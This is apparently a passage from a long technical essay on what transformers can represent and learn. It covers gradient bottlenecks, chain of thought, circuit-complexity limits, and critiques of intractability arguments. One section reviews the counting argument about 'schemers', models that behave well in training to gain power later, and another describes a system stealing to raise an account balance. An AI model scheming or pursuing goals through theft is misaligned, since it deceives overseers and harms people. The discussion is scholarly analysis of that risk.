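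Their transformer had 106 million parameters, excluding those that encode the symbols, and represented each position by a vector of 576 numbers. They trained it on 41 million symbols of text, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With a small vocabulary, it learned the language at most learning rates. Larger vocabularies made it more sensitive to the learning rate, and with the largest vocabulary, no rate they tried worked properly. A sample from a model with a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols repeated its symbol correctly, but a sample from one with 131,072 soon switched to other symbols.

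Godey and Artzi prove that a transformer can represent this language to any desired accuracy for any vocabulary, even with two numbers per position. With 576 numbers, the weights don't need to be extreme. Suppose each symbol has its own random vector of length 1, and its score as the next symbol is 17 times the dot product of its vector with the previous symbol's. Random vectors in 576 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the softmax gives the correct symbol a probability of about 99%, even with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols.

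They attribute the failure to the output layer, which multiplies a vector $h$ of $D$ numbers by a matrix $W$ to get $z=Wh$, one score for each of $V$ symbols. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $g=p-y$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct symbol and 0 for the others. This gradient has $V$ entries, but the layers below receive only $W^{\top}g$, which has $D$ entries. Any part of $g$ that is perpendicular to all the columns of $W$ is lost. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the lost part had 95–99% of the norm of $g$.

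The surviving and missing parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the surviving part still has about 14–31% of the original length. Backpropagation also gives the layers below their exact derivative, $W^{\top}g$, and those layers can't move the scores in the missing directions anyway. But the scores can't move straight towards their targets. To first order, one training step can change the table of scores for all contexts only by a matrix of rank at most $2D$, even counting the changes to $W$, while the ideal change usually has a rank close to $V$.

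SpamLang doesn't fully isolate this cause, because some of the failure may be due to having less data per symbol. The amount of text was fixed, so each symbol occurred about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times with the largest, and those occurrences were bunched together in the same sequences.

Godey and Artzi also trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The rank-4,096 model took 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. But a lower rank also reduces what the model can represent, so the gradient may not account for the whole difference.

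Yarotsky's *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow* proves a more general result about models with fewer parameters than it takes to specify a target. Some targets then lie perpendicular to every direction in which the model can initially move. If such a target is close to the starting point, every small change to the parameters raises the loss, so gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) stays trapped. Under a mild condition on the starting point, gradient flow misses a whole region of targets. A universal model can still have this problem, because some networks of fixed size, with a specially designed activation, can approximate any continuous function.

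For a given distribution of targets, Yarotsky also constructs a model with only two parameters in which gradient flow reaches a randomly drawn target with probability as close to 1 as we like. The construction is highly artificial, but it shows that gradient flow can succeed with few parameters if the model suits the targets.

### Training on the steps

Parity becomes much easier if the model outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new value depends only on the previous value and the next bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that the minima stayed flat for a transformer trained this way, even at lengths of around 300. This intermediate text is a chain of thought, which can change what training finds as well as what a transformer can represent.

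*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to compute parity step by step. The proof uses teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. The paper also shows that a transformer trained only to tell whether a string's first and last symbols match can compute parity when applied repeatedly, without further training.

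*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, the task that statistical-query algorithms need exponential time to learn. With 64 bits, there are about $1.8\times10^{18}$ subsets of size 32. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. From one subset to another, it typically varies by less than a billionth of the size of the model's own gradients, far less than the noise from averaging over 100,000 training strings.

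Kim and Suzuki prove that with exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough. With fewer examples, they rule out only particular polynomial numbers of steps. The proof assumes an adversary can choose small errors in the gradients. It doesn't cover methods that compare training strings with one another, such as solving linear equations for the subset.

Intermediate labels remove this obstacle. Kim and Suzuki arrange the 32 relevant bits in a tree, so that 31 steps each compute the parity of two earlier values. With bits written as $\pm1$, the next value $c$ always satisfies $abc=1$ for the correct pair $a$ and $b$, while the same product for other pairs averages about zero. The gradient therefore points clearly to the correct pair, and with teacher forcing, one large gradient step is enough to direct attention to that pair at every node.

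Experiments on 64-bit strings, in which 32 of the bits determined the answer, agreed with the theory. A model trained only on final answers did no better than chance. A model trained on the intermediate steps without teacher forcing got some steps right but never the final answer, because its early mistakes carried over into later steps. Training with teacher forcing solved the task, as did training with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

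The task was easier than it may sound because a fixed layer of the network already computed the parity of two bits, so training only had to find where to attend. The labels also contain a lot of information about the subset, because whoever writes them must already know it.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, prove a more general result. They consider a model that applies the same next-token rule $T$ times and gives the last token as its answer. The rule comes from a known class with VC dimension $D$, and the tokens are bits. Leaving aside the dependence on the permitted error:

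| | Only final answers visible | All steps visible |
|---|---|---|
| Examples sufficient for learning | proportional to $D\,T$ | proportional to $D\log T$ |
| Efficient whenever fitting a single-step rule is efficient? | not always | yes |

The upper bound for learning from final answers is nearly the best possible, because for some classes fewer than $DT/2$ examples leave an error of at least 25%. Visible steps help because each transcript contains $T$ labelled examples of the same rule. If each step could use a different rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to $T$ even with all steps visible.

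Joshi and colleagues also construct a class of simple rules that can carry out any computation and that a learner can fit efficiently when the training data shows the intermediate steps. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) reports a later result that a single artificial neuron, applied repeatedly, can simulate any feedforward circuit and can still be learned efficiently from its steps. A universal class can therefore be easy to learn from correct records of the steps, but for many tasks nobody has such records.

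### From short programs to guarantees about learning

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP in 2024, a small programming language whose programs compile into transformers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying what transformers of the kind used in language models can do. As Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) define it in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, a program is a list of operations, each of which gives a value at every position $i$ of a string:

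- Yes-or-no operations test whether position $i$ holds a given symbol, combine earlier answers with "not" and "and", or test whether one count is at most another.
- Counting operations give the number of positions up to $i$ where an earlier answer was yes. They can also add and subtract counts, take the smaller or larger of two, or choose between them according to an earlier answer.

The program can also use constants. It accepts a string if its last operation returns true at the last position. To recognize balanced parentheses, for example, a program counts the opening and closing parentheses up to each position. It then counts the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones, and accepts if that count is zero and the two totals are equal.

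No such program computes parity. On a string of only 1s, every yes-or-no operation eventually settles on one answer. A count of its yeses then either stops growing or grows by one at each position, and comparisons between such counts settle too. Parity alternates forever. (Some versions of C-RASP have extra operations that use positions, and this short argument doesn't cover them.)

C-RASP matters for learning because it is connected to length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than any seen in training. Transformers can fail at this even when the rule is very simple. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of 10-bit strings, the models' accuracy on 1,000-bit strings was hardly better than chance, because the extra positions drew attention away from the first. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ fixed the problem.

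*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes this scaling in its model and studies an idealized learner. For each $n$, the learner is given the correct outputs for all inputs of length up to $n/2$. It considers the transformers that accept inputs of length up to $n$ and reproduce those outputs exactly, and picks one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the minimum. Complexity here combines the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for attention between distant positions.

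Their theorem covers any function that one idealized transformer can compute at all lengths, provided the transformer uses position in restricted ways. This includes the functions that C-RASP programs compute. For every function covered, the learner eventually gets all inputs up to length $n$ right. The proof works by elimination. Because a simple correct solution exists, the learner never selects anything above a certain complexity, which leaves only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the learner rules it out once the training data include inputs of that length.

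The theorem doesn't establish how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a proof that no algorithm can compute the required length for C-RASP programs in general, and exponential bounds for a restricted version of the language. Gradient descent doesn't explicitly minimize this measure of complexity either, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep the attention penalty small. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports experiments in which transformers trained in the ordinary way generalized to longer inputs on tasks that a position-aware version of C-RASP can express, so the idealized learner seems to share some of gradient descent's biases.

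Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use short programs to bound the number of training examples a learner needs. Their learner guesses all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. If a random guess computes the target with probability $\tilde p$, then about $\log(1/\tilde p)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$. A narrow transformer can implement a short C-RASP program. A wide transformer computes the same function if some of its weights copy the narrow one and others are zero, which keeps the rest of the network from interfering with the copy. The remaining weights can take any value, so if $M$ weights are constrained and each has $Q$ possible values, $\tilde p$ is at least $Q^{-M}$.

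For a fixed program, $M$ grows in proportion to the width, while the total number of weights grows with the square of the width. This makes the bound much tighter for wide networks than one based on counting all the weights, but it is still very loose. For balanced parentheses, with seven layers, a width of 1,000, 16-bit weights and an error of 1%, the bound is more than 700 million training strings. Finding a fit by guessing could take an enormous number of attempts, so the theorem doesn't show that training can be efficient. It also applies only to new strings from the training distribution, not to longer ones, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues haven't yet tested it in experiments.

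### Counting the goals that fit the training data

Some arguments about AI risk also infer what model training will produce from which models would fit the training data. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers what it calls schemers, models that behave well in training as a way to gain power later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would help with nearly all of them. So there seem to be far more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well, and one might conclude that training will probably produce a schemer.

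Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict form of the counting argument, because the number of possible models of a given kind may be a poor guide to how likely training is to select one. He gives more weight to a looser version: because there are many ways to be a schemer, the possibility deserves serious attention unless something about training rules it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25%, under certain assumptions about how people train advanced models.

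Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks always overfit. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks often succeed.

Counting the functions that fit the training data can give a badly wrong prediction of what a transformer will learn. For example, Hahn and Rofin labelled the 1,024 strings of ten bits at random and trained transformers on up to 512 of them. There are at least $2^{512}$ ways to label the rest, and nearly all give an average sensitivity close to 5. The trained transformers consistently produced labels with a lower average sensitivity.

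Defenders of the counting argument, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, answered that the count should cover programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Many settings can compute the same function, and short programs have an advantage because they leave most of the weights free, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' calculation shows. This count can predict that networks generalize, so the comparison with overfitting doesn't refute it. But it requires a new argument that schemers occupy more of parameter space than models with the intended goals. A schemer's goal might be simple to encode, but the model also has to work out that good behaviour in training serves that goal. Nobody knows how to measure either effect in a real network. Gradient descent also doesn't pick at random among the settings that fit the training data.

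The comparison with overfitting is also weak because overfitting shows up on new data from the training distribution, where a schemer could do as well as a model with the intended goals. Marcus's copying network gave correct answers for strings ending in 0 but failed on 1111. If two goals would lead to different behaviour only in situations that training never covered, we can't tell which one a model has from its success on new data from the training distribution. Belrose and Pope's reply removes one reason to expect scheming but is not evidence that it won't happen.

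Appeals to simplicity are also hard to test. A commenter on the forum post *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* compares two tasks. A tiny circuit can compute the parity of a few unknown bits, but learning it from noisy data is hard. Predicting protein shapes defeated researchers for decades, yet neural networks learned to do it. The commenter asks what notion of simplicity would make the parity task complicated and the protein task simple. This overstates the difficulty of parity over very few bits, since there are only 41,664 ways to choose three bits out of 64, but the contrast is real for larger subsets. Without a measure of simplicity that explains it, neither side can show that its preferred kind of model is simpler for gradient descent.

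The post describes a danger that doesn't depend on counting. Suppose a system learns to predict how its actions affect the balance of a bank account, then searches for actions that raise it. If theft or fraud would raise the balance, a system with accurate predictions will steal. The designers' mistake was their choice of function, since training found the one they asked for.

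## What proofs that a model cannot represent something show

Training can only choose among the weight settings that an architecture allows. If a theorem proves that none of those settings computes a function, training will not learn that function, whatever the data set, loss or optimizer. This conclusion applies to a real system only if the theorem's model class includes that system. A proof that some setting does compute the function is not enough to show that training will learn it.

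A mismatch between the two is harmless if it makes the real system weaker than the theorem's model, because the limit still applies. If the real system is stronger in some respect, the theorem may say nothing about it. (Parity is not an example of such a limit, since transformers can represent it and their trouble with it comes from training.)

### Five cups and a ball

The main negative theorem about transformers compares them with Boolean circuits. A circuit is made of gates, each computing a yes-or-no function of its inputs. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling strings of every length requires a family of circuits, one per length.

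A function is in TC0 if it can be computed by a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$, that all have the same depth and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with $n$. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs.

Parity is in TC0. A majority gate with some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether at least $k$ bits are on, for any $k$. The parity of three bits is odd if at least one bit is on but not at least two, or if all three are on. For 101 bits, the same formula has 51 terms instead of two, at the same depth. The class without majority gates is AC0, which contains neither parity nor majority.

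The class NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow in proportion to $\log n$. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one, and someone reads out a list of $n$ shuffles of the cups. There are 120 possible shuffles, so a table with 14,400 entries can list the result of combining any two into one. A circuit can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on until a single shuffle remains. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for a million, so tracking the ball is in NC1.

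TC0 is contained in NC1. A theorem that David Barrington published in 1989 implies that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could do it, they could compute every function in NC1. TC0 circuits can compose permutations of four or fewer objects.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is even open whether TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

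### Why a single pass stays inside TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) considers a transformer with a fixed number of layers that stores each number in $c\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. It proves that a TC0 circuit family can simulate a single pass through such a transformer, whatever attention function it uses.

Most of a transformer's operations act on a few numbers at a time, and so on a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. A function of $c\log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can store the whole table. The operation that combines numbers from all $n$ positions is the sum in attention, and TC0 circuits can add that many numbers of this precision. A transformer with $d$ layers then needs a circuit of depth

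$$3+(9+2a)\,d,$$

where $a$ is the depth of the adding circuit. With 32 layers this is $291+64a$, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million.

Universality proofs also use tables, but the tables in this proof reproduce whatever the transformer does, so the result holds for every setting of the weights, including the one that training finds.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthens the theorem. It shows that a very simple program can generate the circuits for all input lengths, and that any log-precision transformer is equivalent to a sentence in first-order logic with an added quantifier for "most positions".

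Together with Barrington's theorem, this implies that if TC0 differs from NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the ball at every length in a single pass. For many other tasks, nobody knows whether TC0 circuits suffice. For example, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how information about prerequisites passes through a deep hierarchy of concepts and leaves one such question open.

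### Does the theorem describe a real model?

Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that theorists let a transformer read inputs of any length as a useful abstraction, whereas a real context window might hold 256k (262,144) tokens. Within such a window, the cup problem is a finite task, and a network of ordinary depth could solve it. In the first layer, each position combines its own shuffle with the previous one. In the next layer, it combines results two places apart, then four, and so on. The last position has combined 262,144 shuffles after 18 layers, which is fewer than the 32 layers in LLaMA 7B.

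The theorem implies that each fixed network fails beyond some length, but it does not give that length. It therefore does not imply that a given language model must fail at 100 shuffles, or at any other length that fits in its context window. Adding one layer each time the input length doubles avoids the failure, so the bound limits individual networks more than the transformer design.

Real networks store numbers in a fixed number of bits, such as 16, which makes them weaker on very long inputs than the theorem assumes, so the theorem's limits still apply to them. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with constant precision, a single pass computes only functions in AC0. A transformer with unlimited precision could compute functions outside TC0, but no computer has unlimited precision.

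Circuit bounds also concern the worst case. A network that fails at some length may give only one wrong answer out of an astronomical number, and would then still work well in practice. For the shuffles, however, the worst case can be turned into a typical one. Given any list of shuffles, a random shuffle followed by its reverse is inserted between each shuffle and the next, which leaves the outcome unchanged. One more random shuffle is added at the end and remembered. Each original shuffle is then merged with the inserted ones on either side. The new list has the original length and is completely random, but undoing the remembered shuffle in its outcome gives the answer to the original list.

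A network that got two thirds of random lists right could solve every list by taking a majority vote over many disguised copies of it. TC0 circuits can do both the disguising and the voting. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, even when each input length can have its own circuit, then single-pass transformers get more than a third of random lists wrong at some lengths. This method doesn't work for many tasks, and for those we can infer little about ordinary inputs from a worst-case bound.

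### What intermediate text adds

The theorem covers a single pass, and a language model makes one pass for every token it writes. If the model writes the ball's position after each shuffle, each new position depends only on the previous position and the next shuffle. A small fixed network can carry out that step, so the model can track the ball through $n$ shuffles in $n$ steps, which a single pass probably can't do for every $n$.

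Kolaitis and Sengupta collect theorems on how much a chain of thought of a given length adds. For transformers with log precision:

| Tokens before the answer | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | Only functions in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything that takes linear time, nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly what a computer can do in polynomial time |
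| No limit | Anything a computer program can compute |

The two middle rows assume an idealized attention that averages over the positions with the highest score. The last row holds for the usual softmax attention too.

In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one cell at a time on an unlimited tape. The network has nowhere to store the tape, so each token it outputs records the symbol the machine wrote in one step, the direction it moved and its new state. To read the current cell, the network adds up all the moves to get the machine's position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and takes the symbol from that step's token. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to 1, so the machine is at cell 1, which contains B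 because that is the last symbol it wrote there.

The last row of the table lists the result that transformers are *Turing complete*. This is also only an expressivity theorem, with weights chosen by hand. Arguing from it that language models can learn any computable skill is the strong use of universality again, applied to a larger class of targets. Turing completeness also requires unlimited text, which a model with a fixed context window and no other memory can't retain.

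The table also includes limits. Some problems have been proved, without relying on any conjecture, to take more than quadratic time, so a transformer whose chain of thought has length proportional to $n$ cannot solve them. No transformer can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, however long its chain of thought, but neither can any other computer.

To take a transformer beyond TC0, extra tokens have to carry information from one step to the next. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) studies blank tokens, which give the network more positions to compute with. With log precision and enough of these tokens, transformers can compute everything in TC0, because the added positions can act as a circuit's gates. But a polynomial number of blank tokens doesn't take them beyond TC0, because the network processes the tokens in parallel,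 which adds no sequential steps.

Tools further extend what the system can do. A model that can run code can solve the cup problem by writing a short loop, and the computer then does the $n$ steps. External files can hold what doesn't fit in the context window. The circuit bound still applies to each pass of the network, but not to the whole system. The model must still have learned which program to write.

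### The argument that learning human behaviour is intractable

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the limit they invoke, such as insufficient representational capacity, intractability or unlearnability. The circuit bounds concern representational capacity. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, instead grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists and argue that nobody can find it by machine learning in a feasible time. Their argument has five premises:

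1. Human behaviour comes from a computation, so some program produces it.
2. Building human-like AI by machine learning means solving a problem they call AI-by-Learning. The engineer can sample situations together with what people do in them, and has to find a program of limited size that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance.
3. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would give an efficient method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
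4. Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient method.
5. Any system that people build in practice comes from an efficient method, or from a slow one that they cut short.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will fail to approximate human behaviour, however impressive it looks, and calls such systems "decoys".

The bar in premise 2 is very low. Write $n$ for the length of a situation's description, $B$ for the set of possible behaviours and $B_s$ for those a person might show in situation $s$. The program $A$ has to satisfy

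$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ge\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n),$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ can be as small as $1/n^d$ for some constant $d$. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them is human, $n$ is 100 and $d$ is 2, then being right 50.01% of the time is enough. The method may even fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. The engineer also has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers face a harder problem, so a proof that this one is intractable covers them too.

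In Perfect-vs-Chance, each data point is a string $x$ with a single bit $y$. Either some efficient program of size at most $k$ always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to find out which. If we had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, we could run it on these data several times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, because otherwise no program of that size could do so. This establishes premise 3, provided the method works on these data.

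Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. Premise 4 relies on this theorem and on the standard assumption that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, solves NP-hard problems.

### Which distribution does the proof cover?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that premises 2 and 3 of the argument concern different distributions. The samples in premise 2 come from human behaviour, but premise 3 requires the method to work on whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, even if it has nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those distributions.

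The proof uses no facts about human behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that we could therefore replace "human-like AI" with "classifying the photographs in ImageNet" throughout. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but convolutional networks learned to do it years ago. We could even substitute telling dark images from bright ones.

If we define AI-by-Learning so that the method has to work for every distribution, premise 3 is sound, but premise 2 fails because building human-like AI requires success on only one distribution. The theorem then shows only that no efficient method learns every function that has an efficient program. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this holds under standard assumptions, and cryptography provides examples. Giving the engineer perfect data makes the problem easier in some respects, but requiring success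 on every distribution makes it harder, so we can't infer that the lower bound applies to building human-like AI.

Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, which is NP-complete although many particular formulas are easy to solve. NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of problems. For a single fixed distribution, premise 1 already guarantees that a good program exists, and a method that simply prints that program would be fast, although nobody knows which program to print. A proof of worst-case hardness is therefore the wrong kind of evidence about how hard it is to learn one particular distribution.

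Inductive bias matters for the same reason. No learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems, but convolutional networks have an advantage on natural images because their architecture suits them. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a method exists, and says that the reply leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable.

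The distributions in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to sample from them. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed this restriction. But it still allows distributions that no person would produce, such as the outputs of a cryptographic hash function.

A better rejoinder is that human thought is general. Van Rooij and colleagues emphasize that people can deal with new problems in any domain and, with pen and paper, can carry out any computation, so human behaviour may include hard distributions. Guerzhoy answers that people rarely run complicated algorithms in their heads. If they use paper, the data may include their intermediate steps, which can make learning much easier, as it does for parity. If they follow a known algorithm, code for it may be in the training data. Some human behaviour is unpredictable, such as a message someone encrypts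 with a secret random key, but an AI system that failed to predict it could still be human-like. To repair the proof, someone would have to find a hard part of human behaviour that a system must predict to be human-like.

Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, restate the original conclusion and treat it as proven by the theorem. They add that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. That prediction depends on the step from arbitrary distributions to human behaviour, which neither the theorem nor the rejoinders supply.

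### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's language model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

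A system that does something cannot refute a valid theorem that says it is impossible, but it can show that the theorem doesn't describe the system. It can also refute predictions that go beyond the theorem:

| Claim | Does the proof contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Systems trained by machine learning can't contribute to major new mathematics | Yes |
| A fixed transformer can't track five cups at every length in a single pass | No. Claude makes many passes, and the claim concerns unlimited lengths |
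| No efficient method learns every distribution that has an efficient sampler | No. Success in mathematics is success on particular problems |
| No efficient method finds a short proof whenever one exists | No. The Riemann hypothesis is one theorem |
| AI systems trained on human data don't behave like people | No. Lean tests whether a proof is correct, not whether a person would write it |

The last row matters for a fair reading of van Rooij and colleagues because their argument is about human-like behaviour, and a system could surpass every mathematician without resembling one. They predict that rigorous tests will show AI systems to be unlike people, and a correct proof isn't evidence against that prediction. The result also doesn't show what Claude would have done alone, since Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes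 him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in premise 2. Writing is human behaviour, and ordinary text is better evidence against this inference. If a model chooses among 50,000 tokens and a person might plausibly continue a sentence with any of 100 of them, a random choice is acceptable 0.2% of the time. Language models choose an acceptable continuation far more often than that, including in sentences they have never seen. This contradicts the inference about existing systems but doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations grow without limit.

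## How well expressivity theories predict what trained transformers do

A theory of what transformers can represent suggests, roughly, that trained transformers will succeed on the tasks it allows and fail on the tasks it rules out. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments. None of the theories explained the whole pattern of results. For large language models, always predicting failure would have matched more results than any of the theories did.

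### Seven theories, 19 tasks and three tests

Every task comes in many sizes $n$, such as the number of bits in a string or nodes in a graph. The 19 tasks are:

- four about bits: whether all (or any) of them are 1, majority, parity, and adding two binary numbers
- three about list entries at positions named in the input: returning one entry ("index"), or computing all/any or parity over a few of them
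- two about a few fixed positions that the model has to discover from examples ("sparse" all/any and parity)
- four about nested brackets, with one or two kinds of bracket and with limited or unlimited depth
- three about lookups: find where the current symbol last occurred, take the symbol that came next, and do this one, two or three times in a row
- three about graphs: whether an edge joins two given nodes, and whether a path does, in directed and in undirected graphs.

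Each theory has its own criterion for an easy task:

| Theory | A task is easy if |
|---|---|
| Star-free | a transformer can do it when each attention head reads exactly one position, no later than its own |
| AC0 | circuits of constant depth without majority gates can compute it |
| TC0 | circuits of constant depth with majority gates can compute it |
| C-RASP | a fixed program that counts earlier positions can compute it |
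| MPC (massively parallel computation) | many machines, each holding a small share of the input, can do it in a fixed number of rounds of messages |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | wherever we cut the input in two, the second part and a fixed amount of information from the first determine the answer |
| Sensitivity | the average number of single-bit flips that change the answer grows more slowly than $n$ |

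Sensitivity is the only one of the seven theories that concerns learning, and it applies to only nine of the tasks. AC0 and TC0 are upper bounds, so "easy" under them means only that the theorem doesn't rule the task out. Altabaa and colleagues still count that rating as a prediction of success.

In the first test, they trained four-layer transformers of width 256 from scratch on each task at each size from 8 to 256, using 256 to 65,536 examples and five random starts per setting. They graded a task easy if at least one run at the largest size scored 90%, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect answers 100%. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, this means being right 95% of the time.

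The second test was length generalization. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, again with five random starts, for 135 networks per task. A task was graded easy if at least one network passed the threshold at every size.

In the third test, five pretrained language models received a description of the task, three solved examples and a new input, with reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if any of the five passed at size 128.

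### Compared with always guessing "hard"

The paper's table of predictions and outcomes gives these numbers of matches:

| | Tasks labelled hard | Learning from scratch (19 tasks) | Length generalization (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 12 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 11 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
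| Sensitivity | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | all | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The last row counts the tasks on which the models failed, which is the score for always predicting failure. TC0 and MPC do worse than this baseline on all three tests. On length generalization, C-RASP clearly beats it, as does Sensitivity on the few tasks it covers, but no other theory does. No theory clearly beats it on language models.

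Among the six theories that cover every task, those that label more tasks hard match more results when networks learn from scratch. The number of matches therefore partly reflects pessimism, but C-RASP and star-free also beat always guessing "hard". If the group of easy tasks and the group of hard tasks are weighted equally, always guessing "hard" scores 50% on learning from scratch, TC0 scores 59%, star-free 78% and C-RASP 83%. The language model results include only two easy tasks, so they can barely distinguish the theories.

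How many tasks turn out hard also depends on the design of the experiment. Altabaa and colleagues deliberately included tasks on which the theories disagree, so the 19 are not a random sample of anything. Some of the grades are also close calls:

- The networks solved all/any over named positions only up to sizes between 16 and 64, so the task counts as hard, although it appears learnable with more data. If it counted as easy, C-RASP would drop to 15 matches and TC0 would rise to 11.
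- Sparse parity counts as easy, although at each size from 64 up, at most one of 25 runs succeeded. If most runs had to succeed, every theory would lose a match there.
- For one kind of bracket with unlimited depth, a single network out of 135 generalized to size 256. That network gives the task its grade of easy, and gives C-RASP, TC0 and MPC a match.

With margins this thin, the difference of one match between C-RASP and star-free means very little.

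### Correct predictions with the wrong explanation

Predictions of failure were more accurate than predictions of success. When networks learned from scratch, 34 of the 40 "hard" labels were right, against 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. This is partly because failure was more common, so labels assigned at random would have been right about 57% of the time for "hard" and 43% for "easy". Both kinds of label did better than chance, but "hard" labels did so by a wider margin. Altabaa and colleagues explain the weakness of "easy" labels by noting that they tend to come from hand-built networks or loose upper bounds, neither of which implies that training will find a solution.

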